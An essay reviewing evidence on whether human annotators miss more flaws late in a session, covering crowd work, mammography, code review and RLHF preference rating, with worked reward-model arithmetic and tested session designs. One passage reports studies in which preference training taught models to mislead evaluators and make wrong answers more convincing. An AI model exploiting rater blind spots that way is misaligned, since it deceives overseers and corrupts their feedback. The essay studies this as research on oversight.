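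In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, checked human labels against those of three language models. People had already sorted 1,080 Reddit posts about eating disorders and dieting by topic, and the models then labeled the same posts using the same topics. Mismatches between the models and the human labels rose modestly over the last fifth of the posts. The researchers suggest that the human coders may have become tired or let their standards drift.

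Both kinds of mismatch increased. The models added more topics that the humans had left out, and left out more that the humans had applied. If the humans had only become stricter about applying topics, mainly the first kind should have increased. An increase in both fits lapses or growing confusion better, but it could also mean that later posts were harder for the models, since a mismatch doesn't show whether the human or the model was wrong. The researchers examined 100 mismatches and attributed about 70% at least partly to humans departing from the written definitions, but they didn't report whether this became more common towards the end. They also only presume that people labelled the posts in the order they appear.

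Of 50 cases in that sample in which the models applied a topic and the humans didn't, 31 were in posts to which the humans had already given at least three other topics. The humans may have stopped looking after finding a few, though the researchers note that such posts may also be harder to label. Annotators who must record every flaw in an answer may also stop looking after finding a few, at any point in a session.

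*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) describes the project closest to a proper test. The researchers paid students to judge how clearly Mount Fuji was visible in webcam pictures. About one picture in ten, inserted at random, had already been labelled by a researcher. Across the seven sessions, the median student's active time ranged from 32 to 125 minutes.

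Students matched the researcher's exact label about half the time, and agreement was no lower in long sessions than in most of the shorter ones. The session with 125 active minutes had 53% agreement, compared with 45% for one with 73 minutes. The 32-minute pilot session had the highest agreement of the sessions that ran normally, at 59%, but only two people took part, and one of them ran the sessions. People and conditions differed between sessions, so comparing whole sessions can't isolate the effect of length. Bible and colleagues don't report whether agreement fell between the start and end of a session.

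The exact labels are also an unreliable standard. The researcher relabelled 232 of the pictures three months later and changed 54% of the labels. Sorting pictures into just "good" and "poor" views worked better, with students matching the researcher 89% to 93% of the time in every session.

### How the results compare

| Study | Time scale | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hata and colleagues, crowd work | Up to nine months | Approval by, or agreement with, other workers | Changes of about 1 point, in both directions |
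| Hata and colleagues, experiment | About 40 minutes for the average worker | Obvious planted items | Steady |
| Beck and colleagues | 50 tweets | Share given each label | Down 2.8 and 4.5 points |
| *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* | About ten weeks | Kappa | Down from 0.92 to 0.60 |
| *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* | 50 tweets | How well labels train a program | Early labels seem noisier |
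| Nagy and colleagues | 100 images a day for ten days | Errors found by specialists | No clear change within a day; large gains over days with feedback |
| Matveyenko and colleagues | 1,080 posts | Mismatches with AI | Modest rise in the last fifth |
| Bible and colleagues | Sessions of 32 to 125 active minutes | Agreement with a researcher's labels | Similar across sessions |

The largest decline is in kappa, the measure least informative about accuracy, and it occurred over weeks in which much else changed. The studies with some independent standard found steady performance or, at most, a modest increase in mismatches. None of these studies reports a hit rate for rare, subtle flaws by time since the last break, so they don't show that annotators keep catching flaws throughout a session. They could all have missed a loss like the few per cent per 100 cases among mammogram readers.

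The Mount Fuji project may already have the records for a better analysis. It collected 2,168 judgments of its planted pictures, with the time of each, and the researchers plan to release data. Comparing the judgments from the early and late halves of each session would probably be enough to detect a drop of about four points in good-or-poor agreement.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) publicly released a far larger dataset in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*. It contains six million labels that 2,413 workers gave over several months on a platform run by the Chinese company NetEase. Each label has a timestamp, and the company determined the right answers using algorithms and expert supervisors. An analyst could treat long gaps between labels as breaks, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did with mammograms, and then track each worker's accuracy from one break to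 the next.

Such an analysis would have to allow for gaps in a worker's record that may not be real breaks, because the release keeps at most ten labels per question, chosen at random. The right answers also depend partly on the workers' own votes. The analysis could test whether workers lapse more as a session goes on, but not whether they become less willing to report a rare flaw, because the questions ask them to choose among three options, such as the hand gesture that looks least like the others.

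## Whether raters miss more flaws in model outputs late in a session

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would plant known flaws in model outputs and compare how many of them raters catch early and late in a session. Existing preference data can rarely answer the question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that such datasets typically contain the prompt, the two answers, the rater's choice and often a timestamp. They usually leave out how long the rater had been working and when they last took a break.

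### Judging AI-written text

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the task closest to flaw detection, but did not analyze whether results varied with an answer's position in the session. In the study, 24 professionals judged 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, each 42 to 150 words long. The researchers had changed the final conclusion of seven answers to a wrong one and left the reasoning intact. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, but only 25% in short answers and 31% in long ones. They also wrongly rejected 19% to 29% of the correct answers, depending on length.

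Attention may have flagged during the long answers, but those also took more time and effort to read, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length and fatigue. The seven flawed answers were spread over three lengths, so the medium ones may have contained easier errors. Because the questions came in random order, the researchers could use the records to check whether people caught fewer errors towards the end, but they haven't yet done so thoroughly. The experiment may also be too small, since comparing the early and late halves of its 168 judgments of flawed answers would reliably detect only a drop of about 20 percentage points or more.

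*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) compared early and late judgments on a different task. Judges saw pairs of opinion pieces and chose the one "written by a human", although all the writers had access to the same chatbot. One writer in each pair had received a warning that AI-detection software would scan their work. Judges picked the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their pairs, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last.

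Tabach concludes that judges didn't tire, but few of them had time to. The 251 judges made 1,999 choices, or about eight each, and usually decided from a 150-word preview. They also had little ability to lose, since they picked the unwarned writer only four points less often than the 50% expected from random choice. Even if judges had lost all ability to tell the two groups apart by the last third, a comparison of this size would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change. Neither piece contained a known error, so the percentages don't measure accuracy.

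*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes raters who became more tolerant over a longer period. Three academics assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds, held in different months, with 10, 7 and 6 questions. The paper reports that the raters drifted towards accepting speculative content as "good enough". They also tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. In the last round, one question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter. One chatbot's answer correctly stated that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the raters objected.

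This drift could have several causes. Each round used different questions, and the last round's were designed to mislead. The form also changed, from detailed scores in the first round to yes-or-no error reports in the last. The researchers made these changes partly because they expected repetitive evaluation to tire people. Fatigue is plausible, since evaluators reported an overwhelming mental load. But the analysis is qualitative and doesn't track anyone's judgments through a single sitting.

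*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports how much the quality of preference labelling fell per hour in three groups of five annotators. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the group that only picked the better response, by 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 in the group that used Du's own method, which has separate sliders for supporting and opposing each response. These figures deserve little weight because Du never defines quality or gives a margin of error, and with five people in a group, one careless annotator could account for the difference. If quality is measured from 0 to 1, the first group's decline would also be remarkably large, at almost a third of the scale in four hours.

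Other preference studies try to limit the effects of fatigue without measuring it. *SIPO* (2025) had annotators compare 200 pairs to evaluate a training method for image generators, and let them take breaks whenever they wanted. It shuffled the order for each group of annotators, not for each person, so any late lapses within a group would have fallen on the same pairs.

### Later files in a code review

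Better evidence that order matters comes from code review, in which programmers read proposed changes to a program and look for mistakes. In an online experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed code with two unrelated defects, each planted in a different file. The two files swapped positions between groups. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. Position made no difference to whether participants found the other defect.

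If 60% of reviewers would find the defect in the first file, odds 64% lower mean that about 35% would find it in the last. Since only the position changed, the experiment is good evidence that order can make people miss a planted flaw in something they read. But it varied position within one review, not hours of work. Reviewers may have examined the first file closely and skimmed the last to finish sooner. If so, raters may be most likely to miss flaws in the final paragraphs of a long answer, even when it is their first item of the day.

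Records of real reviews fit this pattern, though less clearly. The same researchers analysed 219,476 pull requests (bundles of proposed changes) and found that files shown earlier received more comments. This may be partly because reviewers mention a recurring problem only once. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined bugs that reviewers had let through in 330,343 pull requests. Among files that developers modified again in the next pull request, the bug rate was 56.7% for files in first position and 61.5% for those in 30th. Only large pull requests have a 30th file, so the later files may differ in other ways. The bug rate also leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught, so it doesn't measure the share of bugs they missed.

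### Datasets that could provide a test

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the group behind the site, published 33,000 of these conversations and votes with its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). According to the dataset's description, *chatbot_arena_conversations*, each vote has an anonymised user ID and a timestamp, so an analyst could order each person's votes. But the votes came from about 13,000 internet addresses, an average of two to three per address, so few people would have voted long enough to tire. Nobody knows which answers contained flaws, either.

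A public collection of human labels on AI-written maths solutions looks more promising. It includes the correct final answers and records who labelled each solution, when they submitted the label, how long they took and whether the solution was a quality-control item with a known label. A solution that ends in a wrong answer must contain at least one wrong step, so an analyst could compare how often people approved every step of such solutions early and late in a session. The result might not carry over to vaguer flaws, such as misleading claims, but it would test the question much more directly than any of the studies above.

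### How missed flaws change the reward

An invented example can illustrate what a decline would do to training. Suppose a rater compares a plain, sound answer with a polished answer that contains a flaw. The rater detects the flaw with probability h and, having detected it, always chooses the sound answer. A rater who misses the flaw prefers the polished answer with probability q = 0.7. The flawed answer then wins with probability

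P = (1 − h)q

A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the two answers scores that differ by the log odds:

reward gap = r_flawed − r_sound = ln(P / (1 − P))

A negative gap favours the sound answer in training, and a positive gap favours the flawed one.

The gap's effect on the language model depends on how hard the developer optimises. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer, relative to the sound one, by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The last two columns of the table assume that these are the model's only two possible answers and that it originally gives each half the time.

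| h | Flawed answer wins | Reward gap | Flawed share after training, λ = 0.5 | Flawed share after training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14% | −1.82 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 28% | −0.94 | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 56% | +0.24 | 62% | 92% |

The reward reverses when the flawed answer wins more than half of the comparisons. That requires (1 − h)q > 1/2, or

h < 1 − 1/(2q)

With q = 0.7, the reversal point is 1 − 1/1.4, so raters must catch the flaw more than about 29% of the time for training to discourage it. Above that rate, the more often raters miss the flaw, the more weakly training discourages it, and below that rate training encourages it. A weaker penalty allows stronger optimisation, which almost eliminates the flawed answer above the reversal point and makes it dominant below.

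The result also depends on what raters do when they miss a flaw. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as picking at random (q = 0.5). The reversal point is then zero, so missed flaws shrink the reward gap but cannot reverse it. If raters who miss the flaw instead choose the polished answer 90% of the time, the reversal point rises to 0.44.

Tired raters may choose whichever answer looks longer or better organised, rather than picking at random. The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study similarly favoured length and references. Fatigue would then raise q as well as lower h, and both changes would make raters more likely to choose the flawed answer.

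### Random order and fixed order

Suppose h falls from 0.8 in the first half of a session to 0.6 in the second. If items appear in random order, the reward model trains on a mix of early and late judgments of every kind of item, so only the average h matters. With an average of 0.7, the flawed answer wins 21% of the time and the reward gap is −1.32.

Random order spreads the missed flaws evenly but doesn't cancel them, because they all push the result in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk generalize this. If a fraction f of judgments comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of preferring an answer by δ, the overall preference changes by fδ, however many raters take part. In the example, half the judgments shift by 14 percentage points, so the flawed answer wins seven points more often. They hypothesize, without direct evidence yet, that distressed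 raters come to prefer emotionally validating answers, but the same arithmetic applies to tired raters who miss flaws.

Showing items in a fixed order makes the error systematic. If long factual answers always come in the second half of the session, their flaws get a reward gap of −0.94, while flaws in earlier items get −1.82. The reward model then penalizes flaws in long factual answers less.

### Do tired raters select for persuasive answers?

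In the example, fatigue alone is unlikely to make training reward answers that hide a flaw behind persuasive writing, if fresh raters usually catch that flaw. A drop of ten percentage points, about the average in Teichner's laboratory data, would reduce h from 0.8 to 0.7. Even a loss of 41 points, the worst result in the experiments with radiologists, would leave h at 0.39, and training would still discourage the flaw, though much less strongly.

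A drop in detection is more likely to make the reward favor answers with subtle flaws, because raters catch fewer of these flaws to begin with. The hypothetical annotator in the earlier example of a stricter criterion flagged 31% of subtle flaws at the start of a session and 16% later. With q = 0.7, an answer with such a flaw would win 48% of comparisons at the start and 59% later, so the reward gap would go from −0.07 to +0.36.

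An average hit rate can hide a reversal for subtle flaws. Suppose raters catch 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average hit rate is 55%, well above the reversal point, but the reward gap is −2.59 for obvious flaws and +0.24 for subtle ones. If the reward model can distinguish the two kinds, training will remove the obvious flaws and encourage the subtle ones.

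A stricter criterion for reporting flaws may harm comparisons between answers less than these figures suggest. A flaw can influence raters' choices even when they aren't sure enough to report it. For example, a faint doubt about a date may be enough to make them choose the other answer. Raters don't have that doubt when they miss a flaw because of a lapse or lost sensitivity.

Experiments suggest that training a model can make its errors harder to catch even when raters aren't tired. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes experiments in which people evaluated a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. With the trained model, 71% and 76% of evaluators made more mistakes in two question-answering setups, and 90% did in a programming setup. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes per question in both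 cases, and the paper reports similar or greater effort on the trained model's programs, measured by time spent and tests written.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found something similar using three AI models, which can't get tired, as raters. They looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that a rater had accepted when it saw only the answer. When the rater also saw the explanation, it caught 72% of these errors in one model's answers before that model's preference training and 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that preference training makes explanations of wrong answers more convincing. Alternatively, the trained model may have solved the easier problems, so that its remaining mistakes were on harder ones, where errors are more difficult to spot.

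The AI raters' judgments agreed only moderately with those of 19 students (kappa of about 0.5). The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. An explanation evidently doesn't necessarily help people who can solve the problem themselves.

Worrying about persuasive answers is therefore reasonable, but tiredness deserves less of the blame. Polished errors gain an advantage whenever raters miss flaws, whether in the first ten minutes or the fourth hour. In the short experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people caught 25% of planted errors in short answers and 31% in long ones, both close to the reversal point of 29%. They judged answers one at a time and might have done better with a sound answer beside the flawed one. But rest won't solve the problem if fresh raters miss that many errors.

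### Fewer errors and less reason to check

Better models may make careful checking harder to sustain. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they also gain less by looking. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse a worker who can either check an AI system's output or submit it unchanged. Checking improves the result only when the system is wrong, so the expected benefit of checking falls as the probability of error falls.

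Suppose a careful check takes 80 cents' worth of a worker's time and finds every error, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. If a fraction p of outputs are wrong, checking raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by p, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $0.80/p. That is $8 if one output in ten is wrong and $80 if one in a hundred is. The employer must also pay this bonus on almost every item, because most outputs are correct without the check.

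Yin and colleagues prove that under simple bonuses of this kind, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but under any scheme based only on observed accuracy, pay must still rise without limit as errors become rarer. Spot checks on ordinary items have the same weakness, since nearly all of those items would pass without any effort from the worker.

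The proof builds on work by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. A system with predictable weaknesses could also help, since people would know where to look.

In theory, planting errors avoids the problem. If 5% of items contain a planted error and each correction earns $16, workers earn an average of 80 cents per item they check, however rare the system's own errors are. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from ordinary items. The model also leaves out false alarms.

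The model assumes that workers know the error rate and calculate accordingly. People seem to do this only partly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they trusted the system. This looks like a deliberate trade-off, but some also described checking less without noticing at the time. Workers can also misjudge an AI system's capability, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses how this affects their effort. A rater who overestimates the system may stop checking while errors are still common.

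*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The paper draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, but it didn't measure how many errors people missed at different levels of reliability.

This kind of complacency could look like fatigue. A rater who starts a project without knowing how often the model makes mistakes may check the first answers carefully, find few errors and then check less carefully. Their hit rate would fall during the session even if they weren't tired, and a break might not restore it. Raters comparing outputs can't just accept one unchanged, but they can save effort by choosing the more polished answer, and missed flaws are most harmful when raters do this.

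When a model becomes more reliable, raters can miss fewer flaws in total even if their hit rate drops. If the share of flawed answers falls from 10% to 1% and the hit rate halves from 80% to 40%, the share of answers with a missed flaw falls from 2% to 0.6%. But the reward gap in the example depends on the hit rate, not on how common flaws are. If raters' hit rate for the remaining flaws fell below 29%, further training on their choices could make those flaws more common again.

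## Session designs that have been tested

An employer who wants annotators to miss fewer flaws can give them breaks, change the order of the items, plant flawed items or send work to people who are less tired. Researchers have tried all four, but mostly on other kinds of work or in simulations, and they rarely counted missed flaws.

### Brief interruptions and real rests

In 2011 the psychologists Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras proposed that people miss more signals over time because they can't keep the goal of a task active in their minds for long. If so, briefly dropping the goal and picking it up again should prevent the decline, even without rest.

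*Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011) describes an experiment in which people kept some digits in memory during a repetitive visual task. Those who recalled the digits only at the end got steeply worse at the task, while those who also had to respond to digits along the way did not. According to the University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011), the experiment had 84 participants in four groups and lasted about an hour, and performance stayed steady only in the group with two of these brief interruptions. As a remedy, such interruptions would take almost no working time.

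A larger experiment did not find the same benefit. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, gave 498 people a visual vigilance task with brief switches to another task, with cues that carried no information, or with neither. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by about the same amount in every group. The experiment had almost six times as many participants as the original, though it didn't repeat it exactly, so brief switches are at best an unreliable remedy.

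Longer interruptions look more promising. In the second experiment of their 2015 study, Helton and Russell interrupted 521 students for a little under two minutes. The table compares sensitivity, measured by A′, just before and just after the interruption.

| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | 0.034 to 0.072 |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | −0.001 to 0.049 |
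| Searching for letters | +0.004 | −0.019 to 0.027 |
| Remembering positions | −0.011 | −0.035 to 0.013 |
| More of the same | −0.043 | −0.065 to −0.020 |

Average sensitivity (A′) fell from 0.900 to 0.865 before the interruption and recovered fully, to 0.913, after rest. Switching tasks seems to have stopped further losses without clearly reversing the earlier ones. This gives Ariga and Lleras some support, although in the first experiment of the same study, students who searched for letters lost about as much sensitivity as those who continued the original task.

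Helton and Russell showed the resting students a countdown because people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the work to resume. Employers should therefore tell annotators how long a break will last.

*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) tested a film break and a change of task in sessions of about half an hour. The 45 students had to press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a landscape film for three minutes, some did a test with colour words, and the rest carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on. Compared directly with that group, switching tasks had a just significant benefit (p = 0.04), but the film's benefit was not significant (p = 0.10).

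In a model that combined speed and accuracy, the two remedies appeared to work differently. After the film, students took in evidence about the rare digit as quickly as before. After the colour-word test, they took it in more slowly but waited for more of it before responding. Rest may therefore preserve sensitivity, and a change of task may make people more careful. This is tentative because each group had only 13 to 17 students. Mind wandering increased in all three groups.

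The main cost of breaks is paid time. A ten-minute break after every half hour of work takes up a quarter of the day, while a two-minute break takes about 6%. The short breaks worked in tasks lasting minutes, but they may not be enough for someone who reads long answers all afternoon.

False alarms can also rise again after breaks, as they did among the English mammogram readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting these experts work without interruption for as long as they choose. The same paper mentions much stricter rules in other fields, such as cervical screening, where regulations require a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

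Advice for annotation projects tends to be less specific about time. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) warn that quality can decline over a session. Gordon works for Prolific, a company that supplies annotators. The three authors recommend testing the instructions, randomising the order and recording the time spent on each item, but do not give a maximum session length or a schedule of breaks.

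### Micro-breaks in crowd work

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested very short breaks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. With these breaks, workers were significantly more likely to keep going when a batch of tasks lasted for hours, and they seemed more engaged. Some of the same researchers later developed the idea into "micro-diversions" in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015).

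The main benefit reported for micro-breaks is worker retention. This is useful because new annotators need time to learn a task, but people who stay longer also do more of their work while tired. If the workers who would have quit were less careful than the rest, average accuracy could fall even though the breaks helped each person. A project that adopts micro-breaks to reduce missed flaws would need to check hit rates separately from retention.

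### Separate and opposite orders

Shuffling the list separately for each annotator prevents them all from reaching the same items when they are tired. Eckman and colleagues recommend it, and it has almost no downside when the items are unrelated. When several items belong to one long document, it makes more sense to shuffle whole documents, so that annotators don't have to reread them.

Two annotators can instead go through the list in opposite directions. Items that come late for one then come early for the other, but items in the middle come in the middle for both.

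Both methods leave annotators just as tired. They help only if annotators differ in the items they see late in a session, so that a fresh annotator can catch what a tired one misses. To estimate the benefit, suppose two annotators each catch 80% of flaws in the first half of a session and 70% in the second, their misses are independent, and a flaw counts as caught if either annotator flags it.

| Order for the two annotators | Flaws caught |
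|---|---|
| The same | 93.5% |
| Shuffled separately | 93.75% |
| Opposite | 94% |

With the same order, the pair catches 96% of early flaws (1 − 0.2²) and 91% of late ones (1 − 0.3²). With opposite orders it catches 94% of all flaws (1 − 0.2 × 0.3). In general, opposite orders raise the share caught by

gain = (h₁ − h₂)² / 2

where h₁ and h₂ are one annotator's hit rates in the two halves. Because the difference is squared, a ten-point decline yields a gain of only half a percentage point. The case for shuffling is therefore mainly that it removes bias.

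### The mammography trial

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested having two readers examine the same mammograms in opposite orders in the English breast screening programme. The trial ran at 46 centres, usually for a year each, and included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch of mammograms, typically from about 35 women, to one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, or opposite directions with either reader going forwards. Because some pairs both read backwards, a reader going backwards couldn't tell whether the other was too.

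| Outcome | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 5,212 (0.87%) | 5,272 (0.88%) |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of the differences was significant. Disagreements didn't increase when readers worked in opposite orders, although the researchers had expected them to because a fresh reader would flag cancers that a tired one had missed. The confidence interval for the difference in detection runs from 2 fewer cancers per 10,000 women to 4 more, which excludes the 5 extra cancers that the researchers had designed the trial to find.

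The trial had some practical weaknesses. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, and at 30 centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. But the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see it. Each batch of mammograms from 40 women also took only 20 to 30 minutes to read, although in laboratory studies nearly all of the decline in vigilance happens within that time.

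More fundamentally, opposite orders are a weak test for fatigue. The researchers hoped to raise detection from 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women to 8.3. If about 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, that is a gain of five percentage points in the pair's hit rate. By the formula above, opposite orders could produce that gain only if each reader's hit rate dropped by about 32 points between the halves of a batch. The trial therefore shows that opposite orders aren't worth adopting to find more cancers, but it would have missed a moderate decline. Comparing early and late cases directly is more informative. A single reader's odds of detecting a cancer were 1.3% lower at the 40th case than at the first, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 5% higher.

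Having the two readers work in opposite orders might still distribute false alarms more fairly. If both readers start with the same women's mammograms, and both recall more women at the start, those women may face more unnecessary tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that reversing one reader's list would spread these recalls more evenly without changing their number.

According to the protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, reversing the case order required no extra staff time, though some readers complained that they had to reverse the paperwork too. An annotation project that already collects two judgments per item could use this method without extra work, but a project that collects only one would have to double its labour.

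### Easy items first

Sorting items from easy to hard lets annotators learn the task on clear cases. This could help because annotators often seem to do their worst work at the beginning.

In a long session, however, this order would leave the hardest items for when annotators are most tired. It would also make fatigue impossible to measure from the hit rate alone. If annotators always catch 90% of easy flaws and 60% of hard ones, their hit rate will fall by 30 percentage points over the session even if they stay alert. A short run of easy items at the start, followed by a random order, would probably keep most of the benefit for learning and avoid both problems.

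### Planted items

Researchers can measure a decline directly by comparing the share of planted items that annotators catch early in a session with the share they catch late. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a set of items with known answers before they start. This is a useful check of whether annotators understand the task, but it can't show how well they work three hours later.

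Detecting a fall takes more planted items than most projects use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in hit rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed in each half of the session is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

or about 580 in total. An annotator who takes 5.2 minutes per pair gets through about 46 pairs in four hours. If one pair in ten has a planted flaw, the project needs around 126 such sessions, and annotators spend about 50 hours on the planted pairs alone.

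This calculation treats the judgments as independent. Stable differences between annotators have little effect on it because each person contributes to both halves, but the number rises if some people tire much faster than others.

Testing a remedy is harder. Suppose an employer gives breaks to half of the annotators and compares the two groups' hit rates late in the session. Differences between people now matter, and the sample must grow by the factor that the mammography protocol used for its batches:

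design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of planted items per annotator, and ρ is how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. If each annotator gets 20 planted items late in the session and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The employer would then need about 566 judgments per group, or 28 to 29 annotators.

Planting flaws can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If 2% of ordinary items are flawed and planted flaws make up a tenth of the list, about 12% of all items are flawed. People usually flag more readily when flaws are more common, so the measured hit rate may be higher than in ordinary work.

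For example, if planted items lower the criterion of an annotator with a d′ of 2.5 from 0.6 to 0.3, the hit rate rises from 74% to 83% and the false alarm rate rises from 3% to 6%. In 1,000 ordinary items, 20 of them flawed, the annotator catches about two more flaws and makes about 28 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if a second person checks every flag, but not if the project discards flagged items.

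If the share of planted flaws stays constant throughout the session, a change in prevalence can't be mistaken for fatigue. Annotators still need time to adjust to that share, so it makes sense to leave the first few items out of the comparison. Planting fewer flaws across more sessions disturbs the work less but takes longer to produce a result.

### Sending work to rested annotators

Software could also assign each item based on estimates of how tired each annotator is. The master's thesis *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* simulated such a system with three groups of 30 invented annotators and five standard datasets. For each item, the system ranked the annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and gave the item to the top-ranked one.

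Fatigue in the simulation depended only on how many items a person had recently labelled. It began at 50 items within two consecutive work periods and rose one level for every 20 additional items. Each level reduced accuracy by 2% in one set of simulations and by 4% in another. The table shows the system's advantage over two simpler systems.

| Compared with a system that used | More correct labels, 2% per level | More correct labels, 4% per level |
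|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy only | 36.8% | 42.3% |
| Past accuracy and mood | 15.9% | 24.4% |

The models trained on these labels improved much less. On average, they were 2.5% and 3.7% more accurate than with past accuracy alone, and on one easy dataset they did not really improve.

These numbers don't measure how much real annotators tire, because both rates are assumptions. The system also had access to the rule that made its annotators worse, so it would naturally choose better than a system without that rule.

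The comparison with past accuracy alone also overstates the system's benefit, because few managers would give one person all the work when 29 others were available. A method that ignores fatigue tends to keep choosing the same top annotators. Each work period had 204 items, so anyone who received all of them for two periods would reach level 18, with a loss of 36% or 72%.

Using such a system with real people would require estimating their fatigue. The thesis suggests asking annotators how tired they are or monitoring signs such as pupil size and heart rate, which many would surely find intrusive. Limiting how many items a person gets in a row would probably provide much of the benefit seen in the simulations without monitoring.
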